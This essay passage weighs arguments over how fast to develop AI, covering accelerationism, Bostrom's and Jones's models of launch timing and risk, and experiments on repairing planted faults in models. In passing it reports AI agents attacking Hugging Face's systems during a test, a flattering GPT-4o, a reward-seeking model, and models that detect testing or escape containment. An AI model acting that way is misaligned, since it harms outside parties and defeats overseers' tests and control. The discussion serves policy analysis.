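Researchers could plant several hidden faults in a model and tell the repair team about only some of them. If fixing the known faults also reduced the others, retraining would be improving the model's general conduct, as optimists expect. If the others persisted or became harder to detect, that would support the critics. The hidden benchmarks in the August study don't test this, because each measured the same fault the agents were trying to fix.

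Developers could also put a repaired model through months of further reinforcement learning, then test whether the repairs lasted. This would show how much each round of correction builds on the last. They could publish when each serious fault first appeared, when they noticed it and when a repair held up. The case for continuing at full speed would be stronger if the delay between a fault's appearance and its lasting repair shrank from one generation to the next while the damage stayed small. If that delay grew longer than the time between models, developers would be building each new system before they had corrected the previous one.

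None of these experiments removes Karnofsky's difficulty that testers can't safely reproduce a loss of control. Success would show that correction keeps working as models improve, but it couldn't establish that the trend continues beyond the models tested. The moratorium advocate relies largely on this limitation, arguing that controlling systems weaker than people provides little evidence that the same methods would control stronger ones. The optimists' argument depends on each generation differing only slightly from the last. Critics who expect the trend to break need a reason beyond the lack of testing.

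### Learning from failures in use

The optimists accept that some deployed systems will fail in ways that affect real people, because laboratory tests can't anticipate everything that millions of users will ask for. Belrose quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who says the only way he knows to align powerful AI is "iterating our way through it, learning early". Learning early is attractive because a weaker system usually does less damage. If a failure causes 1 unit of harm today and would cause 100 in a model two generations later, releasing today's model is worthwhile even if it leads to 20 such failures, provided they teach developers how to prevent the later one.

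Developers learn nothing from a failure if nobody reports it, if they patch only the symptom, or if the later model fails in a different way. The people harmed by early failures may also not be the ones who benefit from the lessons. Users who disliked the flattering GPT-4o could stop using it, but Hugging Face had no say in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it.

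## The accelerationist argument that ignorance favours speed

Technical optimists would keep building AI because they expect to understand it better by doing so, whereas effective accelerationists (e/acc) would keep building even if that understanding never came. They agree with Maier and colleagues that nobody can write down the right goal or foresee where optimisation leads. From this they conclude that nobody knows enough to tell AI developers to slow down.

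The movement began on Twitter. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates its launch to a May 2022 post by "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In the transcribed conversation *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls getting to know bayeslord, another anonymous user, and others while "ripping on" AI safety and people who seek to control others' lives. The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), is a list of short points. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The manifesto links to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

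Both texts consist mostly of assertions with little supporting argument. Their case against epistemic restraint is easier to judge when split into several arguments, since a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Goals nobody can write down

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes states and companies as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources within a larger one, civilisation. Verdon and bayeslord think no authority can steer such a system, because regulators typically foresee only the first- and second-order effects of a rule, and information degrades on its way up to them. They think even total surveillance wouldn't help, because any model that people can understand is too simple for a chaotic system.

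This argument uses the fourth step of the argument for restraint against the regulator. If a developer can't specify what a chatbot should aim at, a government can hardly do so for a civilisation.

But officials can set a limit without choosing a goal. A speed limit doesn't tell drivers where to go. Similarly, to enforce a rule against releasing models that break into other companies' computers, officials have to recognise one bad outcome, but they don't have to rank all the good ones. The argument against fixing a goal also applies to developers. If a system trained on one company's proxy objective gained enough influence, that company would have fixed a goal for everyone else.

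Accelerationists can answer that somebody has to decide which projects count as dangerous, and that the companies this power is meant to restrain will seek to control it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects the worry to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made the complaint in September 2026 about large developers that wanted an exemption from competition law to agree on a pace. The Indian Express quotes him calling them "a cartel by any other name". The risk of capture by large companies is a good reason to write narrow rules and keep the largest companies from drafting them, but it isn't enough to show that there should be no rules.

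### Markets as a way to find errors

Verdon and bayeslord would let competition discover what a new technology is good for. They appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version works for an economy. If a share $p_i$ of it uses method $i$, which grows at rate $f_i$, then

$$\dot p_i=p_i(f_i-\bar f), \qquad \dot{\bar f}=\sum_i p_i(f_i-\bar f)f_i=\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

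where a bar means an average and a dot means a rate of change. Suppose half the economy grows at 2 percent a year and half at 6 percent. The average, 4 percent, then rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster half takes over. If the rates were 3 and 5 percent, the average would rise only a quarter as fast. A rule that makes everyone behave alike therefore slows improvement, which is why Verdon and bayeslord value variety so highly.

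Fitness in this theorem is only a growth rate, however. Suppose method $i$ also has a fixed true value $G_i$ to the people affected. The same algebra gives

$$\dot{\bar G}=\operatorname{Cov}(f,G),$$

a form of what biologists call the Price equation. Competition makes people better off while growth and true value go together, and worse off once the covariance turns negative. If we treat growth as the measure and write $f=G+\xi$, this covariance is $a+c$, the quantity that had to be positive for selection to help in Majka and El-Mhamdi's normal model. So a market is another way of optimising a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it too.

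Andreessen cites an estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value, and takes comfort in the rest going to society. Capturing so little need not make profit a bad proxy for value to society if companies bear the same share of the harm. Suppose one project brings benefits of 1,000 and harms of 100, and a rival project brings benefits of 1,500 and harms of 1,400. A company that receives 2 percent of the benefits and pays for 2 percent of the harms earns 18 from the first and 2 from the second, so it chooses the first. If it pays for none of the harms, it earns 20 from the first and 30 from the second, so it chooses the second, which is worth far less to society.

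Some of the industry's leaders accept that this happens in AI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes Amodei on a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf agrees but doubts that the companies can restrain themselves. He notes that bank regulators have an effect because they can impose serious penalties, and that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could not.

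The best accelerationist answer is that regulators follow proxies too. An official who approves a harmful product gets the blame, but one who blocks a useful product rarely does, because the people it would have helped never find out. A company that misjudges its customers may go bankrupt within a few years, while a bad rule can survive for decades. This argument is strong for ordinary products.

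The argument is weaker for errors that nobody can reverse, because competition corrects mistakes by removing the losers and letting the survivors learn. Suppose 20 developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of making a very serious error. If an error ruins only the developer that makes it, one fails about every five years and the others improve, so having a variety of developers speeds up learning. But if a single error would ruin everyone, that variety adds to the danger, raising the chance of ruin within a decade from about 10 percent with one developer to 87 percent with 20.

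Accelerationists can reply that a lone developer has no rivals to contain its mistakes. Verdon and bayeslord similarly argue that top-down government control fails if the people at the top are corrupt. In the example, though, rivals would have to contain 95 percent of the errors just to reduce the risk to that of the single developer. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post defending Verdon, identifies the main disagreement as whether markets have an "inherently aligning" effect. For irreversible errors, that depends on whether competitors can contain one another's failures nearly every time.

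### Speed for defence

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, in which the d stands chiefly for "defensive". Like the accelerationists, he believes technology has brought enormous benefits and distrusts concentrated power, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He wants faster work on technologies such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, which help people protect themselves without handing control to a central authority.

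In the example of the 20 developers, d/acc would raise the share of errors that others can contain. But general-purpose AI serves both attackers and defenders. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps a company repair them and an intruder exploit them, and the intruder needs only one that nobody has fixed. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In a follow-up from January 2025, he went further than most people who call for restraint and suggested that governments should be able to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if weaker measures proved inadequate.

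### Whether uncertainty is symmetrical

Another accelerationist argument has to be pieced together from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which holds that nobody can reliably predict or control a chaotic system, and that trying to keep civilisation as it is would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure". If so, people can't foresee the effects of slow AI development any better than those of fast development, and their uncertainty gives no special reason to stop.

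Accelerationists can go further and argue that ignorance is a reason to move faster. Suppose a new technology will turn out to be worth either 10 or −10, with equal odds, and people can abandon it at a loss of 1 if it turns out badly. Trying it then brings an average gain of 4.5. If the possible values are instead 100 and −100, and the loss from abandoning it is still 1, the average gain is 49.5, so more uncertainty makes the technology more worth trying. Venture capital, Andreessen's business, works in much the same way, since an investor can lose only the money invested.

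If nobody can abandon the technology, however, the average is zero in both cases, because the gain came from being able to reverse the error, not from the symmetry.

Equal odds also leave open how large each error is. Let $p$ be the chance that going ahead is a mistake, which would cost $L_g$. Otherwise waiting is the mistake, and costs $L_w$. If waiting really does avoid the first error, going ahead is better only when

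$$p<\frac{L_w}{L_w+L_g}.$$

If both mistakes would cause equal losses, the threshold is 50 percent. If the loss from wrongly going ahead would be 20 times the loss from wrongly waiting, the threshold is just under 5 percent. In that case, somebody who has no idea which choice is mistaken, and therefore sets $p$ at one half, should wait.

An accelerationist's best reply is that waiting can also do permanent damage, and not only to people who die before a cure arrives. An agency with the power to slow AI may never give it up. If restraint were as likely to lead to lasting tyranny as scaling is to lead to a loss of control, the two risks would be symmetrical again. But most failures of restraint seem less permanent. A country that stopped building nuclear power stations can start again, though it can't recover the lost decades.

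Accelerationists also appeal to the historical record. The manifesto, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build* (2025), points out that by 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. This is evidence in favour of new technology, but anyone who uses it has given up the claim that the uncertainty is symmetrical. Its relevance also depends on which cases we compare AI with, because very capable AI would be both a new technology and a party more capable than us. New technologies have mostly been good for the people who had them, but when a more capable group or species has met a less capable one, the result has often been terrible for the weaker side.

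### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some people argue for caution on accelerationist grounds. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a half-joking post, claims that supporters of rapid progress should accept safety measures now, because a disaster would turn the public against AI as Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. If a backlash would last 20 years, and a year of caution lowers its probability from 20 to 10 percent, that year prevents an average of two years of delay. A commenter objects that the nuclear accidents all happened in civilian power stations, so the comparison leaves out arms races.

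The writer Venkatesh Rao has joined this side of the argument with *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026). Its tagline, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a soldiers' saying about avoiding hurried mistakes. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the opposite idea, that faster work on capabilities might make progress smoother, among the arguments people make against slowing down. Both sides want smooth progress, but they disagree about whether haste mainly causes accidents or mainly prevents the sudden jump that Belrose feared would follow a pause.

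Accelerationists should find pacing easier to accept than a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines pacing as choosing the speed of development, which includes going faster when security and resilience allow. Accelerationists may still doubt that a government would ever use its powers to speed up development.

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, many critics, not all of whom would call themselves accelerationists, attacked his motives or his means. David Sacks, who had been the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier". According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he thought they should slow their own work if their unreleased models were really dangerous. He opposed their asking for special regulation in return, which he said would look like "blackmail of the public and the political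 system". His position is consistent with the accelerationists' preference for decentralised decisions, but it doesn't address a developer's fear that a less careful rival will carry on.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, made a similar accusation shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He said that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Huang also has a commercial interest, because rapid AI development increases chip sales.

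Different forecasts may explain the dispute better than the accusations do. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay criticising opponents of the employees' letter in July, says that the speed these opponents have in mind is very high by historical standards but "not all that fast". Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over several decades has much less reason to seek extra time for correcting mistakes than someone who expects most of the change within two years.

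### Physics and the value of growth

Verdon and bayeslord also have a view about which results are good, which they base on physics. Citing the physicist Jeremy England, they describe life as matter that has adapted to capture energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. E/acc, in their words, follows the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

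The exponential comes from a theorem by Gavin Crooks about systems that an outside force pushes away from equilibrium:

$$\frac{P_{\text{forward}}(W)}{P_{\text{reverse}}(-W)}=e^{(W-\Delta F)/k_BT}.$$

Here $W$ is the work done on the system, $\Delta F$ is the change in its free energy, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The difference $W-\Delta F$ is the energy lost as heat. If a process loses $10\,k_BT$, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal. This is why changes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo. The theorem compares a process with its own reversal, not one possible future with another, so it doesn't show that the universe favours large civilisations over small ones.

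Even if physics did favour growth, that wouldn't make growth good. A reader's comment under the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Calling growth inevitable doesn't help the argument, because an inevitable process would not need a movement to speed it up.

The best reply is to set the physics aside and argue that conscious minds are good and that more of them would be better, which is a respectable position in ethics. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* attributes a similar view to Verdon, that a world with less consciousness has less value. But then energy use is only a proxy for what matters, and a poor one, since a forest fire releases in hours the energy that its trees took decades to store. Andreessen's measures are closer to people's lives. In a passage quoted by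 Gizmodo, he argues that falling prices benefit everyone who buys anything. But prices don't measure the value of things nobody buys, such as clean air.

Verdon and bayeslord connect growth with consciousness by claiming that "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, would lose out to conscious ones. They offer little support for this beyond suggesting that consciousness appears once a mind is large and complex enough. If they are wrong, competition could produce an enormous civilisation in which nobody is conscious. Consciousness would then be like one of the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

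### What may replace humanity

Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must move into non-biological forms to spread beyond Earth. He and bayeslord compare people who resist this to a species that fears its own descendants, and point out that humans would never have evolved if such fear had prevailed. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, places the movement in an older tradition of enthusiasm for mind uploading and space settlement.

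They accept that humans may not remain the most important minds. Critics sometimes describe this as indifference to extinction. The post defending Verdon calls that a smear, because he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone and would regard a loss of consciousness as bad. This defence is sound but limited, because it depends on his forecast. If conscious machines replaced humanity and flourished, a view that counts only the total amount of consciousness would give him little reason to object.

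Andreessen rejects that bargain. In his manifesto, as Jones (2023) reports in Fortune, he expects the human population to pass 50 billion and declares, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." He does accept the risk of moving fast, in return for prosperity and lives saved. Misspecification is a bigger problem for him than for Verdon, because he needs AI to go on working for people. A post-humanist might count a civilisation of conscious machines as a success even if their goals were unintended.

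*AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, reports that by November 2026 critics had accused Anthropic, which had asked for a slower pace, of "Handoverism", or planning to hand power over to AI. Amodei replied at length. The newsletter's author disagrees with the critics only because he thinks there is no plan at all.

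## The cost of delay weighed against the risk of error

Andreessen accepts the risks of speed partly because he expects AI to save lives, while people who want a slower pace worry that AI might kill people. A single calculation can include both concerns, since a delay postpones cures but may also lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of a world population of 8.3 billion. If advanced AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75 percent of the people alive today. Counting only existing lives, the delay would save at least as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would end only a tenth of deaths,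 a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

The figure needs a small correction, because deaths during the delay are a loss only if an immediate launch would have gone well. If the yearly death rate is $m$ and the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone is $p$, the reduction needed is roughly $m(1-p)$.

| Risk if launched now | Reduction a year's delay must achieve | As a share of the risk |
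|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

To justify a year's delay when the starting risk is 1 percent, safety work during that year would have to remove three quarters of the risk, which would be difficult. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the work would have to remove only a thirtieth of it. Two people who value lives in the same way can therefore disagree about delay because their estimates of the starting risk differ.

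The economist Charles Jones points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same cases where it could transform living standards. Someone who expects AI to cure nearly every disease can't easily assume it will be too weak to do much harm.

### Life-years and future generations

Most people who die in a given year are old, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill children. Suppose that people saved by better medicine gain an average of 10 years, and that people would lose an average of 40 years in an extinction. To be worthwhile, a year's delay then has to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.19 percentage points. But if AI could make old people young again, someone who died at 80 would lose centuries of life, much like someone who died at 20, and the figure would return to about 0.75.

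Counting future generations lowers the figure much further. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 100 billion future people, the delay needs to achieve less than 0.06 points. With 10 trillion future people, it needs less than a thousandth of a point.

The acceptable risk from launching AI does not fall to zero, because something else could end humanity while people wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the one-off danger of launching. If threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove it, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

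Selfish people should accept more risk than that, since a person's chance of dying each year is usually higher than humanity's chance of extinction. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that lowers the risk from 20 to 5 percent might lead a selfish developer to launch when it would otherwise have waited for something better.

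### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom works out which timing for developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is best for people alive now. He leaves future generations and unusual considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, for later work. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than Russian roulette, because people who decline it will die anyway.

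His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

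or when $x$ is below 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is 33 percent.

These limits don't show that anyone should launch at such a risk, because people could also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk decline over time as $p(t)=p_0e^{-rt}$, where $p_0$ is the starting risk and $r$ is the rate of safety progress. Let $m_0$ be the death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the much lower one after a successful launch. The best moment comes when

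$$r\,p(t)=m_0\big(1-p(t)\big)-m_1.$$

On the left is the speed at which waiting lowers the risk, and on the right is the speed at which it costs lives. This is the break-even sum again, with a small correction because some people would die even after a successful launch. Solving for the waiting time gives

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

and if the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

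Bostrom sets the annual death rate, $m_0$, at 2.5 percent so that the average remaining life is 40 years. But people don't die at a constant rate. Only about 0.75 percent of those now alive will die in the next year, and most of the rest will die decades later. For short delays, the model therefore overstates the harm of waiting more than threefold. The table compares the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at the actual death rate.

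| Starting risk | Risk falls 10% a year, 2.5% die yearly | Risk falls 10% a year, 0.75% die yearly | Risk falls 50% a year, 2.5% die yearly | Risk falls 50% a year, 0.75% die yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 25 years | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |

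The 11-, 20- and 25-year waits are somewhat overestimated, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise. Using the actual death rate still makes a considerable difference. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is best under Bostrom's figures if the starting risk is below about 19 percent. At the actual death rate, that limit is about 6 percent.

Faster safety progress doesn't always shorten the wait. With Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 20 percent, people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting would reduce it too little. They should wait 8 months if it falls by 10 percent a year and 2.6 years if it falls by 50 percent. If it falls by 90 percent a year, they should wait only 1.3 years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

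The answer also depends on how people value their own futures. The following four cases all assume a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch at once. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the centuries they might gain count for less, and the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, they should wait 4.4 years.

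### Phases, tests and changing death rates

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, so Bostrom divides the future into phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't define precisely. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months of phase 2, because researchers can study the AGI itself and use it to help them. He expects fast progress to continue for about a year, followed by several years of slower progress, after which there is little more to gain.

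Under these assumptions, the best plan usually includes a pause of a few months to a few years once AGI exists. Hurrying through phase 1 is often best because it leads sooner to the period when safety work is most productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei, by contrast, wants developers to take extra time before models reach critical levels of capability.

Bostrom's timing depends on people safely containing an AGI while they study it. In his model, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. He allows for a more dangerous world during phase 2 by doubling the ordinary death rate, which shortens the best pause slightly, but he doesn't include the chance that the system escapes then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to release them. If that kind of danger grows with capability, hurrying to AGI and pausing there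 may be riskier than it is in his model.

Better medicine would favour a longer wait. If people learned that ordinary medical research would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and lose less than they would by waiting ten years with today's medicine. A critic of the paper complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission favours an early launch, because most of his tables assume that death rates stay the same until AI arrives.

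Another version of the model adds safety tests. Nobody knows the system's risk at the start of phase 2, and seven values from 1 to 99 percent are equally likely, with an average of 50 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. Passing lowers the estimate to 24 percent and failing raises it to 64 percent. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. Bostrom notes that this plan is useful only if the people in charge let the results decide. The plan also requires dangerous systems to fail more often than safe ones, which may not hold for models that can tell when they are being tested.

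The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year gains far more from an early launch than someone with a 0.2 percent chance. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom infers that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

He doesn't recommend a policy from this, because nobody controls the date and attempts to change it could backfire. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security might move AI work into the military. Hardware could keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards, as Belrose also feared. A short pause might also become permanent.

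### Objections to counting only existing people

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, even though its calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical difficulties. Bostrom replied that he was analysing one moral view that could form part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that he would not endorse it on its own. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The commenter's prediction is plausible, because the 97 percent limit is easy to quote without the later models, in which waiting is often the better choice.

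Another objection is that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences, but suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since young people who have time to wait may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake. But the wish for humanity to continue favours delay, and no matching preference for an earlier launch offsets it.

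The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random tenth of humanity. Jones makes the same assumption, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that allowing for this would lower the risk they accept.

In the same discussion, a supporter of faster AI argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. A critic replied that nobody can sue a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, so failing to speed up medicine is different from harming patients. If harming people is worse than failing to help them, the break-even calculation should count deaths from a launch more heavily than deaths from a delay, and most of the people a launch would put at risk have never agreed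 to it.

### Barnett on the moral worth of AI successors

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company and considers himself an effective altruist, disputes the usual argument for giving future generations so much weight. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, favour delaying AI. He says they argue that extinction would destroy nearly all future value while a delay would only postpone it, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs the harm a delay does to people alive today.

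Barnett answers that this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity could build one of their own. Utilitarians judge outcomes by their total well-being or satisfied preferences, whoever has them. If the AIs had experiences or preferences that matter, a consistent utilitarian would have no built-in reason to prefer a human future. Barnett concludes that the usual argument depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

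He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, such as by showing that AIs would not be conscious or would create great suffering, but he complains that supporters of delay rarely do so. He also agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but he thinks anyone who objects on their behalf should also count the medicine they would miss if AI were delayed. If a ten-year pause would lower the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 percent, he estimates that about 680 million people, some 8 percent of the population, would die during the pause. He thinks that people who put the risk below about 15 percent have good personal reasons to want faster AI.

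The break-even sum can include his view of AI successors. Let $w$ be the value of an AI civilisation as a share of the value of the human one it replaces, $N$ the number of people alive, $F$ the number of future people and $D$ the number who die during a year's delay. The delay must then lower the risk by about

$$\frac{D}{N+(1-w)F}.$$

With 100 billion future people, this figure is 0.06 points when AI successors are worth nothing ($w=0$), 0.34 points when $w=0.9$ and 0.75 points when $w=1$. So Barnett's objection removes the whole effect of future generations only if AI successors would be just as valuable as humans. With 10 trillion future people and $w=0.9$, the figure is 0.006 points, and the usual argument is almost unaffected. If $w$ is slightly above 1, human extinction can even count as a gain under the formula, which many people will take as a reason to reject the calculation.

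Critics of Barnett reply that he needs evidence that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. He answers that it could be better or worse, so nobody should assume by default that it would be worse. The formula uses the average of $w$ over all these possibilities, which is 1 if values of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, but only 0.5 if the civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or exactly as good as ours.

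Other critics say that people can judge a future only by their own values, and that their descendants are far more likely than AIs to share those values. Barnett points out that every generation dies and leaves the world to others with somewhat different values, and that human data will shape AIs too. Misspecification is relevant to $w$ because an AI that took over would have learned its goals by training on proxies. Those goals might include much of what people value, because the AI learned from their writing, or its main goal might be something like a high score, as it was for the reward-seeking model Hacker-Opus in its tests.

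Barnett's argument about people alive today also depends on how fast delay reduces the risk. His ten-year pause lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, too little to justify the delay if only existing lives count. One critic accepts this calculation but expects a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. At that rate, delay is worthwhile even for someone who gives future people no weight. The size of the risk alone, such as Barnett's 15 percent, therefore doesn't determine whether delay is worthwhile. At a risk of 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes a fourteenth of that risk.

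### Jones on growth and risk aversion

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ but carries a chance $\delta$ of ending humanity each year. People should keep using it as long as

$$\delta\,v(c)<g,$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption $c$. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so $v$ is roughly 6.

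If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and $\delta$ is 1 percent, people should use it until $v$ reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and $v$ reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. At $\gamma=2$, well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If $\delta$ is 2 percent, they shouldn't start using AI at either value of $\gamma$.

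In his second model, AI poses a one-time risk when people adopt it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. Halving the death rate here means doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

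At $\gamma=2$ or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but longer life can justify more. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, because people are trading one risk of death for another. In the model, halving the death rate raises the total value of the future by about a third even if nobody gets richer, so people could accept a risk of about 25 percent for longer life alone.

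Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk at $\gamma=2$ from 7 to 3 percent. When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent. This increase seems to contradict the usual argument that concern for future generations favours caution. It arises because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so refusal denies longer lives to every later generation, whereas a delay of a few years would deny them almost nothing.

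The limits in the table therefore don't show when to proceed. Suppose people would accept a risk of 29 percent, the present risk is 25 percent, and a year's work would lower it to 20. They should wait, because reducing the risk by five percentage points is worth far more than a year of benefits. Jones mentions this possibility but doesn't model it. Houlden (2024) extended the model to pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to a correction from August 2025, an error affected the published results, and a pause is worthwhile in some cases when the corrected code is used.

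*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much consumption a society should give up to avoid the risk of extinction, and reaches a more cautious result. The planner in its model would sacrifice a substantial share of consumption even when that risk can never rise above a level that looks almost negligible. The share is largest when the planner cares most about the distant future and expects AI to bring fast growth, because extinction would then destroy more.

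### Where misspecification enters the sums

None of these models includes a training objective, so they represent misspecification indirectly, through the starting risk and the speed at which safety work lowers it. The starting risk also covers other dangers, such as people using AI to make weapons, and better objectives would do little about those.

Suppose the total risk is 10 percent and delaying AI for a year to work on objectives would remove a quarter of the risk due to misspecification. If misspecification accounts for 8 of the 10 points, the delay removes 2 points, nearly three times the reduction needed to justify it when counting existing lives. If misspecification accounts for only 1 point, the delay removes 0.25 points, which is too little to justify it. People who think misuse is the main danger therefore have little reason to delay AI for better objectives, even if they consider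 AI very dangerous.

Gan treats catastrophe as an irreversible loss of control to AI systems with unintended goals, so his model covers no other dangers. To keep the most capable model within his monthly limit on risk, safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity he infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he infers, meeting the limit requires delaying AI by more than a year.

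Gan counts the cost to customers but not the deaths that occur because cures arrive later. At the inferred productivity, customers lose about 4 percent of the value of five years' AI services under the cheapest plan of this kind. They lose 13 percent at the lowest productivity for which his plan still works. The plan reduces the risk from 75 to 8 percent. If we count the lives of people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it achieved only a fiftieth of that reduction.

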